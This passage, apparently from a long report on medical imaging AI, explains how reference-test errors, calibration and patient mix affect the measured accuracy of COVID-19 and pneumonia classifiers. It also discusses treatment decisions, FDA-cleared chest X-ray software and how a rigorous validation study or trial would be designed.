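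The Siemens prototype tested in Ulm gave scores that were too high overall to be probabilities of COVID-19. Calibrated probabilities should add up to roughly the number of patients with the disease. Even without the 25 fungal cases, the prototype's scores add up to about 78, but only 52 patients had COVID-19. The developers may not have meant the score as a probability, but a doctor could easily read it as one.

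Training pushes a network toward calibrated scores. Suppose that 80% of the training scans with a certain appearance have the COVID-19 label. The average penalty for those scans is lowest, at 0.50, if the network scores them 0.8. It rises to 0.59 if the network scores them 0.6 and to 0.64 if it scores them 0.95. But a large network can also memorise individual training scans and lower the penalty further by scoring them near 0 or 1. It then tends to be overconfident about new scans.

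Even perfect calibration holds only for the mix of patients in which it was measured. Suppose a network is calibrated on a test set in which 29% of scans show COVID-19, as in COVNet's. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, and dividing by the pre-test odds of 0.41 gives a likelihood ratio of 9.7 for that score. In a clinic where 2% of patients have COVID-19, multiplying the pre-test odds of 0.0204 by 9.7 gives odds of 0.20, so only about 16% of the patients who score 0.8 have the disease. In a wave where 60% of patients have COVID-19, about 94% of those who score 0.8 have it.

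If only the frequency of the disease has changed, a hospital can correct every score with this calculation, using the share of cases in the original data and the share among its own patients. The correction fails when the patients without the disease also differ, because that changes the likelihood ratio of the score. In the example of the two comparison groups, the ratio dropped from 9.0 to 2.4 when look-alikes replaced most of the clear lungs, although the share of COVID-19 cases was the same. The hospital would then have to collect its own scans with reliable diagnoses, recalibrate the program, and repeat this when influenza season begins.

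### Infected patients with a negative swab

Researchers measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration against a reference test, and errors in that test affect the measured values of all three. Suppose a program correctly identifies 90% of infected patients and 90% of uninfected ones. Researchers test it on 1,000 people, half of them infected, and their reference test is an RT-PCR that misses 30% of infections.

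The swab is positive in 350 people, and the program flags 315 of them, so its measured sensitivity is the correct 90%. The swab is negative in the 500 uninfected people and in 150 infected ones. The program flags 50 of the uninfected people and 135 of the infected ones. Because the researchers count those 135 correct detections as false alarms, the measured specificity is 465 of 650, or 72%. If only 5% of the 1,000 people were infected, the swab would miss only 15 infected people and the measured specificity would be 89%. The distortion is therefore largest during a wave, when researchers collected most of their COVID-19 data.

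Estimates of how often the first swab misses an infection are uncertain. In *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*, Arevalo-Rodriguez, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2020) reviewed 34 studies of 12,057 confirmed cases and estimated that the first test could miss 2% to 54% of cases in a comparable setting. They rated the evidence as very low certainty. They also counted a miss only when a later swab was positive, which leaves out infected people who never tested positive.

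Part of the variation comes from timing. Mallett, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *At what times during infection is SARS-CoV-2 detectable and no longer detectable*, combined 1,619 test results from 1,023 infected people. Swabs from the back of the nose were positive in 89% of tests in the first four days after symptoms began and in 54% after 10 to 14 days. Mallett and colleagues think both figures are probably too high. Consolidation tends to appear around the later of these two periods. Infected patients whom a single swab labels "not COVID-19" will therefore often be in that later period, when their scans look most like other pneumonias.

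In the Cochrane review, among 177 people whose first RT-PCR was negative and whose later one was positive, about 76% had a CT scan that suggested COVID-19. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 45% to 92%. If the first swab had been used as the reference standard, all of these suggestive scans would have counted as false positives.

### A positive swab and another cause

A patient can also be wrongly labelled as having COVID-19 pneumonia when a swab correctly detects the virus but something else caused the pneumonia. Mallett and colleagues found that some people still tested positive 46 days after their symptoms began. Such a person could recover from COVID-19, develop bacterial pneumonia a month later and be recorded in a dataset as having "COVID-19 pneumonia".

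If this is true of 10 in every 100 swab-positive patients, the program in the example flags 81 of the 90 real cases and 1 of the other 10. Its measured sensitivity is 82% instead of 90%, because the researchers count nine correct rejections as misses.

For other viruses, researchers can estimate how often this happens by swabbing healthy people. Jain and colleagues found an organism in 2% of 238 adults without symptoms and in 27% of 192 pneumonia patients from the same area and months, which is good evidence that most of the organisms were related to the illness. The gap is narrower for rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. *Hidden in plain sight*, a review, reports rhinovirus in 4% to 8% of adults without symptoms and in 12% to 33% of children under four. In one study, it was found in 19% of adults with an acute cough or lower respiratory infection and in 4% of those without symptoms. If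 the sick adults carried it by chance as often as the healthy ones did, roughly a fifth of their positive swabs were coincidental. Rhinovirus accounted for 6 of the 36 "viral pneumonias" that Elmokadem and colleagues showed their radiologists.

### Mixed infections

Some patients have pneumonia from two causes at once. Jain and colleagues found both bacteria and viruses in 3% of their patients. *Pathogen identification and outcome in adult patients with community-acquired pneumonia in Switzerland* reports mixed infections in 9.5% of 478 patients, or about a quarter of those with a detected organism. Among cases with a detected organism, Walker and colleagues found both bacteria and viruses in 21% of the severe cases and 9.6% of the others.

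A classifier with mutually exclusive labels cannot correctly describe a patient with two infections. If a patient has both COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia but the dataset labels the scan "COVID-19", training penalises the network for any probability it assigns to bacterial pneumonia, and testing counts a bacterial diagnosis as an error. Researchers can avoid this by giving each organism a separate yes-or-no score, so that two can be high together, but they then need laboratory tests for every organism in every patient. Many studies leave out mixed infections, which makes the labels cleaner but the test cases easier than the patients a hospital sees.

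### Labels from radiology reports and hospital records

The examples so far assume that the reference test and the program make unrelated errors. Unrelated errors usually make a program look worse than it is. When the two make the same errors, the program looks better.

Labels taken from radiology reports can hide errors that a program shares with radiologists. If a radiologist writes "COVID-19" for a patient with organizing pneumonia because of its peripheral ground glass, a program that learned the same association will give the same answer, and the study will count the program's mistake as correct. Accuracy against such labels measures agreement with radiologists, regardless of which disease the patient has.

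The choice of reference can also change what the program has to detect. *Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening* describes CovBaseAI, an X-ray program trained only on images from before the pandemic. Its sensitivity ranged from 66% to 90%, depending on whether the reference was RT-PCR or radiologists' opinion. If an infected patient has a positive swab but clear lungs, a negative result from the program counts as a missed case when the reference is RT-PCR, but not when it is radiologists' opinion.

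Diagnoses in hospital records also contain errors. *The role of empiric atypical antibiotic coverage in non-severe community-acquired pneumonia* cites a study of 48 Michigan hospitals in which 2,079 of 17,290 adults treated for community-acquired pneumonia (12%) had been inappropriately diagnosed. If 12 of every 100 images labelled "pneumonia" come from people without it, a program with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags about 80 of the 100. These errors are unlikely to be random, because doctors tend to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients whose scans look like it, and the same scans will mislead a program.

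### Pneumonias with no organism found

The largest gap in the reference is that doctors find no organism in many patients. Jain and colleagues ran one of the most thorough searches for causes, at five hospitals in Chicago and Nashville between 2010 and 2012. They tested blood, urine, throat swabs and, where they could get it, sputum. They found no organism in 62% of the 2,259 adults who had pneumonia on a chest image and samples for both bacteria and viruses. More recently, the Swiss study found none in about 62%, and Walker and colleagues, who relied on tests ordered in routine care, found none in 70% of 22,809 patients.

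Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why tests might not find a pathogen. Doctors rarely take samples from deep in the lung, and only 272 patients in the study produced high-quality sputum. Many patients had already received antibiotics. Some organisms weren't on the list of tests, and some illnesses may not have been infections.

A study that tests a classifier only on patients with a confirmed organism leaves out this majority. Suppose the classifier names the right cause in 90% of the confirmed cases, which make up 38% of all patients. Its accuracy over all patients could be as low as 34%, if it is wrong about everyone else, or as high as 96%, if it is right about them. Neither extreme is likely, but the study can't narrow the range. If researchers instead put the unexplained cases in a group such as "CAP", the label only reflects which tests came back negative. Some of those patients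 may have COVID-19 that the tests missed, and the program is marked wrong when it correctly identifies them.

### Why reviews of CT accuracy disagree

These problems help explain why published figures for the same scanner and disease vary so much. *A Literature Review on the Relative Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest CT Scans* (Al-Momani, 2024) compared studies in which the same patients had both CT and RT-PCR. Specificity ranged from 25% to 96% across the four studies that reported it.

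The 25% specificity comes from the study of 1,014 people in Wuhan, which counted people with a negative swab as uninfected in the middle of an epidemic. Reclassifying the likely infections among them raised the figure to 64% in the first section's calculation. The 96% comes from a study of 82 people in which doctors repeated the RT-PCR before they accepted a negative result. CT was also negative in 46 of the 48 people who stayed negative. Repeating the swabs doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because a study from Rome also repeated its negative swabs, within 24 hours, and found a specificity of 56% (Kovács, Palásti and colleagues, 2020, *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19*).

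Kovács and colleagues tried to show the effect of the reference by treating CT as the truth and grading RT-PCR against it. By this measure, RT-PCR had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 83% in the Wuhan data. Their abstract presents the range of 83% to 100% from this analysis as a possible specificity for CT, but their table gives it as the specificity of RT-PCR. This comparison shows only that each test looks poor when the other serves as the truth, not how accurate CT is. The choice of reference can also make RT-PCR look perfect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis comparing the diagnostic accuracy of initial RT-PCR* reports a specificity of 100% for RT-PCR, but notes that the reference in most of the studies was a later RT-PCR.

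Even pooled estimates of CT's specificity for COVID-19 differ widely. Al Khalil, Absi and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of COVID-19 at a Glance*, report that Cochrane's pooled specificity was 18.1% in the first edition of its review and 80.0% in the third, six months later. *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR* found 46%. The table adds the reviews above and shows what each would imply for a patient with a 30% chance of COVID-19 before the scan.

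| Review | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive CT | Probability after a positive CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, September 2020 | 86% | 18% | 1.05 | 31% |
| *A systematic review and meta-analysis comparing the diagnostic accuracy of initial RT-PCR* | 95% | 31% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Meta-analysis cited in *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* | 94% | 37% | 1.5 | 39% |
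| *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR* | 87% | 46% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Bourdoncle and colleagues | 89% | 57% | 2.0 | 47% |
| *Diagnostic value of chest computed tomography imaging for COVID-19* | 91% | 71% | 3.1 | 57% |
| Cochrane, March 2021 | 88% | 80% | 4.4 | 65% |
| Cochrane, May 2022 | 87% | 78% | 4.0 | 63% |

The sensitivities differ by at most nine percentage points, but the specificities differ by more than 60. A positive CT barely changes the patient's probability of having the disease according to the first Cochrane estimate, but doubles it according to the latest.

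Al Khalil and colleagues suggest that specificity rose because radiologists began to use scoring systems such as CO-RADS, which define a positive scan more strictly, and because later studies were better. The 2022 Cochrane edition gives the first explanation little support. Across its 69 CT studies, specificity still ranged from 10% to 99%, and the definition of a positive scan did not explain the spread. The type of reference test didn't explain it either, but this doesn't rule out an effect of swab errors, because the reviewers compared broad categories of test, and the size of the distortion also depends on when patients were swabbed and how many were infected. The reviewers judged the risk of bias from the reference test to be high or unclear in 64 of the review's 98 studies.

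The mix of patients without COVID-19 probably matters too. Al-Momani expects CT to be less specific outside a pandemic wave, when influenza and other infections make up more of the people with a cough and an abnormal scan.

The Cochrane reviewers excluded case-control studies, in which researchers collect patients with and without the disease separately. Most of the AI studies described earlier, including COVNet's, collected their scans this way. COVNet's specificity of 96% and the pooled 78% for radiologists therefore come from different kinds of comparison group, so the gap between them does not measure how much better the network reads a scan.

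## What imaging AI can be used for when pneumonia is suspected

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department in January after three days of fever and cough. Her X-ray shows a hazy opacity at the base of each lung, and a program scores it 0.8 for COVID-19. Within a few hours her doctors must decide whether to isolate her, which drugs to give, and whether she has an infection at all. Several diseases that need different treatments could produce this X-ray.

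### Isolation

A patient with COVID-19 may infect others if the hospital puts her in a shared ward. During a wave, hospitals often group COVID-19 patients together, so a patient with influenza could catch a second virus if the hospital places her with them because of her scan. A single room avoids both risks until a virus test gives a result. If the first swab is negative but her doctors still suspect COVID-19, they repeat it.

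An image is usually ready before the swab result, and a pattern typical of COVID-19 is a good reason to repeat a negative swab. A normal scan is not a good reason to end isolation, however. Hefeda describes a study in which 3 of 21 infected patients had a normal CT, and one of the three developed a ground-glass opacity three days later. Individual signs are also weak evidence for distinguishing COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias. The halo sign, a nodule with a rim of ground glass, appeared in 26% of patients with COVID-19 and 21% of those with other viral pneumonias, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

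In early February 2020, laboratories in Hubei province could not keep up with demand for virus tests. The fifth edition of China's national COVID-19 treatment plan allowed doctors there to count a suspected case as "clinically diagnosed" if imaging showed pneumonia, without a positive virus test. Hubei first reported these cases for 12 February, when they made up 13,332 of its 14,840 new cases. The sixth edition, issued about two weeks after the fifth, dropped the category.

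The rule was defensible as an emergency measure. If 60% of suspected patients had COVID-19, a positive CT with the accuracy reported in the latest Cochrane review would raise a patient's probability of having it to 86%. About one in seven of the people isolated on that basis would have had something else.

Radiology societies in other countries advised against CT as a first-line test. In March 2020 the American College of Radiology recommended reserving it for hospitalized patients with symptoms and a specific clinical need. It noted that the CT findings overlap with those of influenza and other infections, and that staff have to decontaminate the scanner room after an infectious patient. In April the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, advised against routine imaging for patients with mild illness and a low risk of getting worse. It accepted imaging to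 help sort sicker patients where rapid virus tests were unavailable. Hefeda was more favourable, concluding that CT could be used to screen people with symptoms in a pandemic because it was available and fast. These positions differ mostly over how long a hospital has to wait for a swab result. Where a virus test takes an hour, there is little reason to use CT for this purpose.

### Antibiotics after a positive virus test

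Suppose the woman's swab is positive for influenza A and negative for SARS-CoV-2. Antibiotics don't act on viruses, so her doctors have to judge whether bacteria have also infected her lungs. Antibiotics started before a bacterium is identified are called empiric.

In *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia*, the American Thoracic Society's panel made four suggestions about empiric antibiotics for adults who have symptoms and imaging evidence of pneumonia and have tested positive for a respiratory virus. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), which appointed half of the panel's experts, agreed with two of the suggestions.

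| Patient | Panel's suggestion | Votes in favour | IDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient without other illnesses | No empiric antibiotics | 14 of 15 | Agrees |
| Outpatient with other illnesses | Empiric antibiotics | 11 of 15 | Disagrees |
| Inpatient, pneumonia not severe | Empiric antibiotics | 12 of 15 | Disagrees |
| Inpatient, severe pneumonia | Empiric antibiotics | 15 of 15 | Agrees |

All four suggestions are conditional, meaning the panel expects most patients to want the suggested treatment and a sizable minority not to. The evidence is of very low quality. The panel's search returned 3,895 articles, but none compared antibiotics with no antibiotics in such patients.

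Klompas, Al-Hasan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) Position Statement* that the IDSA supported 8 of the guideline's 10 recommendations but did not endorse it, because the process allowed only a yes or no to the whole document. The IDSA objected that the other two would give antibiotics to many people who have only a virus, putting them at risk of *Clostridioides difficile* colitis, organ damage and allergic reactions. Wider use would also breed resistant bacteria. Klompas and colleagues also argue that studies overstate how often bacteria are involved, because doctors take sputum more often from the sickest patients and bacteria can live in the airways without causing disease.

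The panel worried mainly that delaying treatment of a bacterial infection could be dangerous. Klompas and colleagues answer that delay is linked to more deaths in septic shock but rarely in patients without sepsis. Their argument seems stronger for patients who are not severely ill, although it also rests on observational studies. Ramirez, Jones and colleagues (2026) stress in their reply, *Balance Versus Bias*, that equal numbers of experts from the two societies had approved the update. Deresinski (2025), in *Community-Acquired Pneumonia Guidelines*, blames the lack of reliable evidence rather than the way the panel worked.

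Both societies start with the virus test. The image establishes that the patient has pneumonia, but its pattern doesn't determine which row of the table applies. The panel lists consolidation among the factors that favour antibiotics, but it based that list on clinical experience, observational studies and knowledge of the disease process.

How often bacteria are also found in viral pneumonia varies with the virus. Studies detected them in about 25% to 30% of patients with pneumonia from viruses other than SARS-CoV-2. Among patients hospitalized with SARS-CoV-2 during the pandemic, a review of 24 studies found a rate of 3.5%, although a later analysis questioned that result. The gap also appears in intensive care, where I.M. Matters' *Easing away from antibiotics for CAP* (2025) cites rates of nearly 34% with influenza and 9.7% with SARS-CoV-2.

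In the study by Jain and colleagues, consolidation had a likelihood ratio of 1.24 for bacteria. If that ratio held for mixed infections, consolidation would raise a 25% probability of bacteria to 29%. Procalcitonin, a blood marker that tends to rise in bacterial infection, has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% to 80% at best. If both were 80%, a low result would reduce the probability of bacteria from 25% to about 8%, still more than twice the pandemic figure for SARS-CoV-2.

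The woman had influenza, but if her doctors had relied on the program's score, they might have withheld antibiotics because bacterial infection is rare in COVID-19. If the program had labelled her pneumonia "bacterial", they might have given antibiotics and never looked for the virus.

### Antivirals

The common antivirals each work against only one virus. Oseltamivir blocks an influenza enzyme, and nirmatrelvir blocks a SARS-CoV-2 enzyme. Both work best early, oseltamivir within about two days of the first symptoms and nirmatrelvir within five.

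The woman is already on her third day, so a wrong label could delay the right drug past the time when it helps most. It could also expose her to needless side effects, because doctors give nirmatrelvir with ritonavir, which can raise blood levels of other medicines dangerously.

A chest image is little help in choosing between the two drugs. In the Munich study, radiologists were little better than guessing at classifying scans as influenza or not. A swab that tests for both viruses settles the choice. While doctors wait for the result, the number of local influenza cases that week is a better guide than the X-ray. For hospitalized patients with suspected influenza, they often start oseltamivir before the result arrives.

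### Steroids

In severe pneumonia, the immune response can damage the lungs, and steroids dampen that response. The Society's panel suggests steroids for inpatients with severe community-acquired pneumonia and recommends against them for other inpatients. In the trials of severe cases, 9.8% of patients on steroids died, compared with 15.1% of the others. The panel estimates that treating 17 patients prevents one death, with a confidence interval from 11 to 110. A large trial that reported later found no benefit in short-term mortality, so the true effect may be smaller.

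Chest images help establish how severe pneumonia is. A patient has severe pneumonia if they need a ventilator or drugs to maintain blood pressure, or if they meet at least three of nine minor criteria. One of the nine is opacities in more than one lobe. Software that finds opacities and identifies the lobes they are in can help assess that criterion without determining the cause of the pneumonia.

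The decision to give steroids still depends on the cause of the pneumonia. The panel excludes influenza pneumonia from its suggestion because observational studies link steroids to harm in these patients, although most trials left them out. For COVID-19, a large trial found a strong benefit, particularly in patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilator. Doctors may also give steroids if they suspect Pneumocystis, even when the pneumonia isn't severe.

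If the woman became severely ill, doctors who mistook influenza for COVID-19 could give her a drug that may be harmful, and doctors who mistook bacterial pneumonia for influenza could withhold a drug that may save her life. Organism tests are the best available way to identify the cause, but they can be negative when an infection is present.

### When the opacity may not be an infection

The same woman might instead have had radiotherapy for lung cancer ten weeks ago, with swabs negative for every virus on the panel. The image would then be more useful, because her doctors could lay the radiation plan over a CT scan and check whether the haze lies where the beam passed. If it does, radiation injury is likely, but an infection can start in irradiated lung too. Testing fluid from deep in the lung can help rule out infection.

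A blood test for natriuretic peptides, which the heart releases under strain, and an ultrasound of the heart help identify heart failure. A CT scan with contrast dye can show a clot in the lung's arteries. If her cancer treatment included a checkpoint inhibitor, the date of the last dose is also important, and a scan can't show it.

If doctors treat radiation injury as bacterial pneumonia, the patient receives antibiotics that can't help, and the steroids she needs come late. If they treat an infection as radiation injury, she may take high doses of steroids for weeks while the infection spreads. The commercial tool that Giordano and colleagues tested rated 11 of 36 patients with radiation injury as being at high risk of COVID-19, so it could lead doctors to mistake radiation injury for infection. The American Thoracic Society's panel advises stopping antibiotics if the diagnosis of pneumonia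 is doubtful and another disease explains the illness better. Its guideline does not cover patients with weakened immune systems, including those on chemotherapy, although some of the most important diseases that resemble pneumonia occur in these patients.

### Finding and marking opacities

Software can still be useful when someone may have pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared many programs for chest images, usually for much narrower tasks than the 2020 papers attempted.

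ChestView US, from the French company Gleamer, is a typical example. The FDA (2025) cleared it for adults with symptoms such as cough, breathlessness or pain. The program draws boxes on an X-ray and labels each as a nodule, a consolidation, an abnormality of the pleural space, or an abnormality of the mediastinum (the central region of the chest) or hila (the roots of the lungs). It uses dotted boxes for less certain findings and solid boxes for more certain ones. Radiologists and emergency doctors use it while they read the X-ray themselves, and under the terms of its clearance it doesn't replace other diagnostic tests.

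In Gleamer's test on 3,884 X-ray examinations, the AUC was 0.952 for consolidation. Gleamer's definition of consolidation, like the radiologists' own, implies no cause.

To get this type of clearance, called a 510(k), a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Gleamer compared ChestView US with Aorta-CAD, a program that marks a calcified or widened aorta. The FDA accepted that both mark regions of a chest X-ray for a doctor to consider. The clearance is good evidence of what a product is for, but not of whether patients recover faster when doctors use it.

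In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a network that learns general patterns from very many images before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) lists its findings as nodules, consolidation, mediastinal and hilar abnormalities, and pleural abnormalities, the same four categories as ChestView US. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) gives similar examples. The foundation model may let DeepHealth add findings faster, but to add "influenza" the company would still need images paired with reliable influenza test results, from hospitals that also supplied images of the diseases that look like it.

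Other recent clearances follow the same pattern. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect covers findings in the lung, pleura, hila, heart, bone and mediastinum (Hall 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*). In November 2026 Qure.ai announced clearances for two CT programs, one that finds and measures lung nodules and one that measures calcium in the heart's arteries (Pennic 2026, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*). Exo's ultrasound program helps emergency doctors find pleural effusion and consolidated or collapsed lung, but the program is not for clinical diagnosis, according to the clearance summary that the software firm Innolitics publishes online.

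None of these clearances specifies a pathogen, and neither do the nearest equivalents from 2020. In May of that year, Aidoc announced that the FDA would allow its software to flag CT findings associated with COVID-19. Imaging Technology News (2020) gave ground-glass opacity as the example and described it as non-specific. *CuraCloud's AI brain software expands to chest CT* (AuntMinnie) uses similar wording for CuraCloud's product.

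Software that helps doctors find opacities can be useful, though the measured gains are modest. In a test of qXR-Detect, 18 doctors read 301 X-rays with and without the software. With it, their AUC across all findings rose from 0.847 to 0.872, according to the clearance data on Innolitics. A stricter measure, which also requires the doctor to mark the right place, rose from 0.689 to 0.751. This larger gain suggests the software helped doctors locate abnormalities more than it helped them decide whether an X-ray was abnormal.

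Software that drafts radiology reports could suggest a cause of pneumonia. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a tool in development that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same designation for another company's report-drafting software. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. Radiologists often write phrases such as "consistent with viral pneumonia", and a program that learns from their reports may write them too. A doctor could mistake such a phrase for a test result.

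### Ordering the reading queue

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read images. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, flags X-rays with suspected pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The clearance summary on Innolitics describes it as a passive tool that doesn't alert specialists directly or point to a part of the image.

Suppose 60 X-rays are waiting and a radiologist needs five minutes for each. The fortieth patient would wait more than three hours. If the software flags 12 X-rays, including that patient's, and the radiologist reads those first, that patient's X-ray is read within the first hour, and the patients whose X-rays weren't flagged wait up to an hour longer. A false alarm delays other patients. If the software misses a case, the radiologist still reads that X-ray, either at its original place in the queue or later.

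The same error rates do much less harm in triage than in a program that decides whether to isolate someone. Triage also doesn't require knowing the cause, because an X-ray with extensive opacities should be read early whether the patient has influenza, heart failure or bleeding into the lungs.

### Measuring extent

Radiologists can grade by eye how much of the lung is affected. In one CT score that Hefeda describes, each of the five lobes gets 0 points if it is clear, 1 if up to 25% is affected, 2 for up to 50%, 3 for up to 75% and 4 above that. A patient with 30% of each lower lobe and 10% of each of the other three affected scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 out of 20. If the disease grows to fill 50% of each lower lobe, the score is still 7. Software that measures the volume of affected lung could show this change, which makes it useful for following a patient from one scan to the next.

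The extent of pneumonia also matters for treatment. For adults with non-severe pneumonia who become stable, the American Thoracic Society's panel suggests three or four days of antibiotics instead of five or more, but it lists extensive disease and dense consolidation among the reasons for a longer course.

The measurement can be wrong. The Siemens prototype in Ulm often labeled poorly ventilated lung as ground glass, and a shallow breath can make healthy lung look denser. Doctors would need to compare scans taken at a similar depth of breath and check the areas the program outlined. They should not read a high percentage as a sign of a particular disease.

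### Combining images with symptoms and laboratory results

If the image lacks the information to identify the cause, researchers can give a program additional data, as in the radiomics study that added clinical information to CT measurements.

Mei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled rapid diagnosis of patients with COVID-19*, combined CT with symptoms, laboratory results and history of exposure. All 905 patients had RT-PCR tests, and 419 were positive. On 279 test patients, the combined program had an AUC of 0.92 and was as sensitive as a senior chest radiologist. It also identified 17 of the 25 infected patients with normal CT scans, all of whom the radiologists had classified as negative. This is strong evidence that the other information helped, since the radiologists found nothing abnormal on those scans.

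But exposure to a known case was an unusually informative clue in early 2020, when most people in China had not encountered the virus. It is much less informative once the virus circulates everywhere, so a program trained on data from those months could give it too much weight.

Clinical data can also contain confounders. In the augmentation study by Bai and colleagues, a raised white cell count was far more common in the comparison patients than in those with COVID-19, so a program that received the count would have scored very well on that test. Researchers would have to check the laboratory values for shortcuts, as they do the images.

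A combined program also has to improve on a virus test that gives a result within hours. It may be most useful after that test, for judging whether a patient with a confirmed virus also has bacteria in the lungs. The American Thoracic Society's panel asks for research on tailoring antibiotics to the virus, the severity of illness and blood markers. Images could be considered alongside these factors, and a trial could measure whether they help.

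In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Such a system could ask the woman about radiotherapy and order the swab, while the 2020 classifiers had to answer from the image they received. Simulated cases don't show how well MAI-DxO would handle real patients with pneumonia.

### A study that could support naming a cause

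A company that wanted to sell a program that labels an opacity "COVID-19" or "influenza" would need a study that tests whether the program recognizes the disease or only the source of the images. A convincing study would enroll consecutive patients with suspected pneumonia, scan them on the same scanners during the same months, and test them all for the same organisms. Radiologists would judge the same patients with the same information as the program. Doctors would repeat a negative test if suspicion remained. The doctors who assigned the final diagnosis would not see the program's answer or, as far as possible, the scan. They would record each organism separately, so that a patient could be recorded as having two.

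The researchers would fix the program and its threshold before the first patient arrived. They would then report specificity for each look-alike disease, which requires many patients. If the true specificity against influenza is 90%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 influenza patients:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

The study would need about 1,400 patients if one enrolled patient in 10 had influenza, and about 14,000 if one in 100 had radiation injury. For radiation injury, recruiting extra patients from the same hospitals' cancer clinics would be more practical, as long as the researchers reported those patients separately.

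They would also have to state in advance how they would count patients in whom no test found a cause, who might be the majority.

Accuracy alone would not show that patients benefit. The American Thoracic Society's panel found no studies comparing patient outcomes between lung ultrasound and X-rays, and it asks for randomized trials of different imaging approaches that measure treatment, recovery and cost. A trial of a program that names the cause of pneumonia could work the same way, showing doctors the program's label for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

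A trial would need about 290 patients per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in antibiotic prescribing from 80% to 70%. It would need about 8,100 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 6% to 5%. Most trials would therefore measure prescribing. They would also have to count late treatment of bacterial infections, return visits and infections acquired in hospital, because a program can reduce antibiotic use by missing patients who need antibiotics.
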